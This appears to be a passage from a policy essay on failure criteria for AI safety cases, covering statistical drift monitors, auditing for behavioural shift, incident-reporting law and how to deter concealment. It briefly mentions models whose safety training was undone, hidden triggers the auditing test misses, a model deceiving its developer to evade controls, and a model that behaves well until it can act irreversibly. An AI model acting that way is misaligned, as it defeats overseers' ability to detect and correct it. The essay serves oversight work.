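One experiment compared the betting method with simply watching a running average. A model had to recognise images unlike those in its training data, and such images became steadily more common. The permitted error rate and the permitted chance of a false alarm were both 10%. A running average of the 50 most recent results raised the alarm after 77 steps on average, but it broke the false-alarm limit for 71% of the model settings tested. The betting method took 349 steps on average and stayed within the limit for every setting.

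Their analysis also shows that a change takes longer to detect when it comes late. Restarting the office agent's counter solves this problem.

A regulator may also want to know whether the model in use is still the one it approved. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check by sending the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, scoring both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and using a statistical test based on betting to detect a difference in the scores. The regulator needs no access to the model's internals and can set a tolerance for small changes. The researchers tried the test on three open models, which they trained further to undo their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test caught even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time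 within 2,000 prompts. Comparing each original model with itself gave false alarms less than 5% of the time.

Changing a model for one purpose can also change how it behaves in other tasks. When Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on several sets of unrelated tasks, the most toxic version was trained on a set that included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. This supports the draft's rule that the safety case expires with the next update. But the test isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour only when a certain phrase appears. It could easily miss a fault that deletes records once per 100,000 sessions.

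A safety case may rely on a model's stated confidence. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which checks whether the relation between a model's predictions and actual outcomes has changed. In 10,000 simulated runs, it raised false alarms in 3.8% and detected the change in 96.2%. It took an average of 77 observations to detect a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that at first affected only some kinds of input.

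An older method called ADWIN did better on the same data, with 0.9% false alarms and much shorter delays. But its false-alarm guarantee covers only a single window of data, so its false-alarm rate over years of use is unknown. Farran also warns that PITMonitor may raise an alarm when a model improves and may miss brief deviations. PITMonitor is therefore better suited to detecting slow deterioration than a single disastrous session.

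### An alarm that never stopped

A guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) describes a case where they failed completely. The system it tested corrected the forecasts of existing models as new data arrived, using records of electricity use, traffic and weather, among others. A betting monitor tracked the forecast errors and triggered a response if they seemed to have changed. On artificial data that met the monitor's assumptions, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real records, with no errors added, it raised alarms in all 135 runs. If the assumptions had held, alarms would have been expected in no more than about seven of those runs.

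Some of those alarms might reflect real changes in electricity use or weather. But *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the alarms could occur without any change. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 outcomes used to judge them, yet the monitor treated them as separate evidence. In a simulation with no change, this overlap alone increased the number of runs with alarms from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts that started 96 steps apart solved the problem in the simulation when the system wasn't learning.

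An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If every morning it checks the number of failures in the past 30 days and treats each check as new evidence, it counts each failure 30 times. The draft avoids this by counting each failure once. Its bet also needs a weaker assumption than Han and Qu's monitor did, namely that each session's chance of failing is at most the claimed limit, whatever has happened so far.

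The response did more damage than the false alarms. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the response switched on, and the forecast error rose to about 12 times what it was without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the error grew so large that the researchers had to stop every run. Han and Qu traced this to the part of the response that partially reset the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. A simple limit on how much any one extreme error could change the corrections helped most, but it came with no statistical guarantee.

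Han and Qu therefore recommend running the actual monitor on data where nothing is wrong and publishing the number of alarms. The office agent's developer could do this by feeding the monitor simulated sessions that fail at exactly the claimed limit. The developer should also rehearse the withdrawal before release, to check that the agent can switch to reading and drafting without losing customers' half-finished work.

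Han and colleagues also found that when a system keeps adjusting, its monitor can miss a lasting change because the system's errors soon return to normal. The errors of the original, unadjusted model stay high, so a developer who updates the agent every week should keep a frozen copy and run both on a sample of tasks.

### Connecting the criterion to the rest of the case

A failure may undermine several claims, and somebody has to work out which. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software for this. Developers write the safety case in a computer-checkable form and link its claims to safety performance indicators. When the evidence changes, the software helps identify the parts of the argument that need revision, and people decide what to do about them. The paper demonstrates the idea on a template for a safety case about a model's ability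 to carry out cyberattacks. It stresses that the original argument still has to be right, especially for the most severe risks, because updating a case after a catastrophe is too late.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) goes further by using the indicator readings to update the numerical confidence in each claim while the system runs. A safety manager can set a rule in advance, such as increasing human oversight when disbelief exceeds a certain level. Lee and colleagues doubt that developers of the most capable models could do all this soon. Developers would have to check large volumes of operating data continuously and revise the argument automatically whenever the model's behaviour changed, and common standards for doing so don't yet exist. The office agent's criterion needs only a count of sessions and a list of failures, so a developer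 could start with that.

The law already requires some developers to report serious incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

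The code also comes close to requiring a failure criterion. Before releasing a model, a developer must explain why its risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. But the code doesn't require those conditions to include a number, so "a significant increase in incidents" might be enough.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception is reportable even if no one has been hurt. Losing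 a set of customer records would not normally qualify.

Neither text sets a number of failures at which a developer must withdraw its safety case, so the developer still has to write a failure criterion. Both texts ensure that someone outside the company hears about the worst failures, information that an outside reviewer needs to apply the criterion.

### Objections to committing in advance

A developer may define failure so narrowly that nothing counts. The draft's phrase "anything else of similar harm" helps, but reviewers could interpret it narrowly too. Before release, a regulator can test the definition by applying it to a few dozen past incidents from similar products. If the definition leaves out incidents that customers and engineers consider serious, the developer has to rewrite it. The developer should also publish how many events the reviewers excluded, because fifty exclusions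 and no failures would be a reason to look at the definition again.

A developer could instead claim a higher failure rate than it expects, to make the criterion harder to trigger. This is much less of a problem, because customers can see the claimed rate and compare it with a competitor's.

A strict criterion may also discourage people from reporting failures. If one early failure can take the product off the market, an engineer who finds one has a strong reason to classify it as something else. A written criterion may worry the company's lawyers too. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators could later use a safety case to judge whether a developer was negligent, and a clear criterion would make that judgment easier.

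The best way to discourage developers from hiding failures is to make hiding a failure worse for them than having one. The criterion can require immediate withdrawal if the developer concealed a serious failure, whatever the score. It can also reward good detection. Suppose auditors plant fake failures and the developer's staff report only half of them. The auditors can then count only half of the agent's sessions when calculating the score. A first reported failure at 5 million sessions would give a score of 5.5 instead of 2.4, bringing the developer closer to withdrawal. A regulator can also promise to treat prompt compliance with the criterion as evidence of good faith.

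The objection about harmful shutdowns is more serious. A clinic might rely on the office agent to send test results, and patients could suffer if it stopped overnight. A less disruptive action is a better response than a higher withdrawal threshold, which would also keep a dangerous agent running. Under the draft, withdrawal ends the agent's power to delete and pay but lets it keep reading and drafting, so the clinic's staff could still send the results themselves. For cases that nobody foresaw, the criterion can let a named official delay the action for a few days if they publish their reasons. The delay needs a time limit because an open-ended one could be used to ignore the criterion.

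Finally, a criterion based on serious failures can be met only after somebody gets hurt. Near misses can often give the same warning sooner. Suppose the developer's tests suggest that safeguards stop 100 unauthorised actions for every one that gets through. A limit of one serious failure per 100 million sessions then implies at most one near miss per million sessions. If the agent is ten times as dangerous as claimed, the first serious failure will take 10 million sessions on average, but near misses will occur about once every 100,000 sessions. Five near misses in the first 500,000 sessions would give the same divided bet a score of about 370.

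That score counts against the claim about near misses, but it counts against the claim about serious failures only if the ratio of 100 to 1 is right. Five blocked deletions may show that the safeguard works well, as the developer might argue. But if the agent attempts ten times as many unauthorised deletions as the safety case predicted, the developer has misunderstood the agent, and the next attempt may be of a kind that the safeguard doesn't recognise. Near misses should therefore have their own threshold, and crossing it should lead to an investigation rather than withdrawal.

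Some harms come without warning. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something irreversible would produce no near misses, and its first serious failure might be its only one. The failure criterion for such a harm has to rest on evidence from before deployment, such as a test in which the model shows an ability that, according to the safety case, it lacked.
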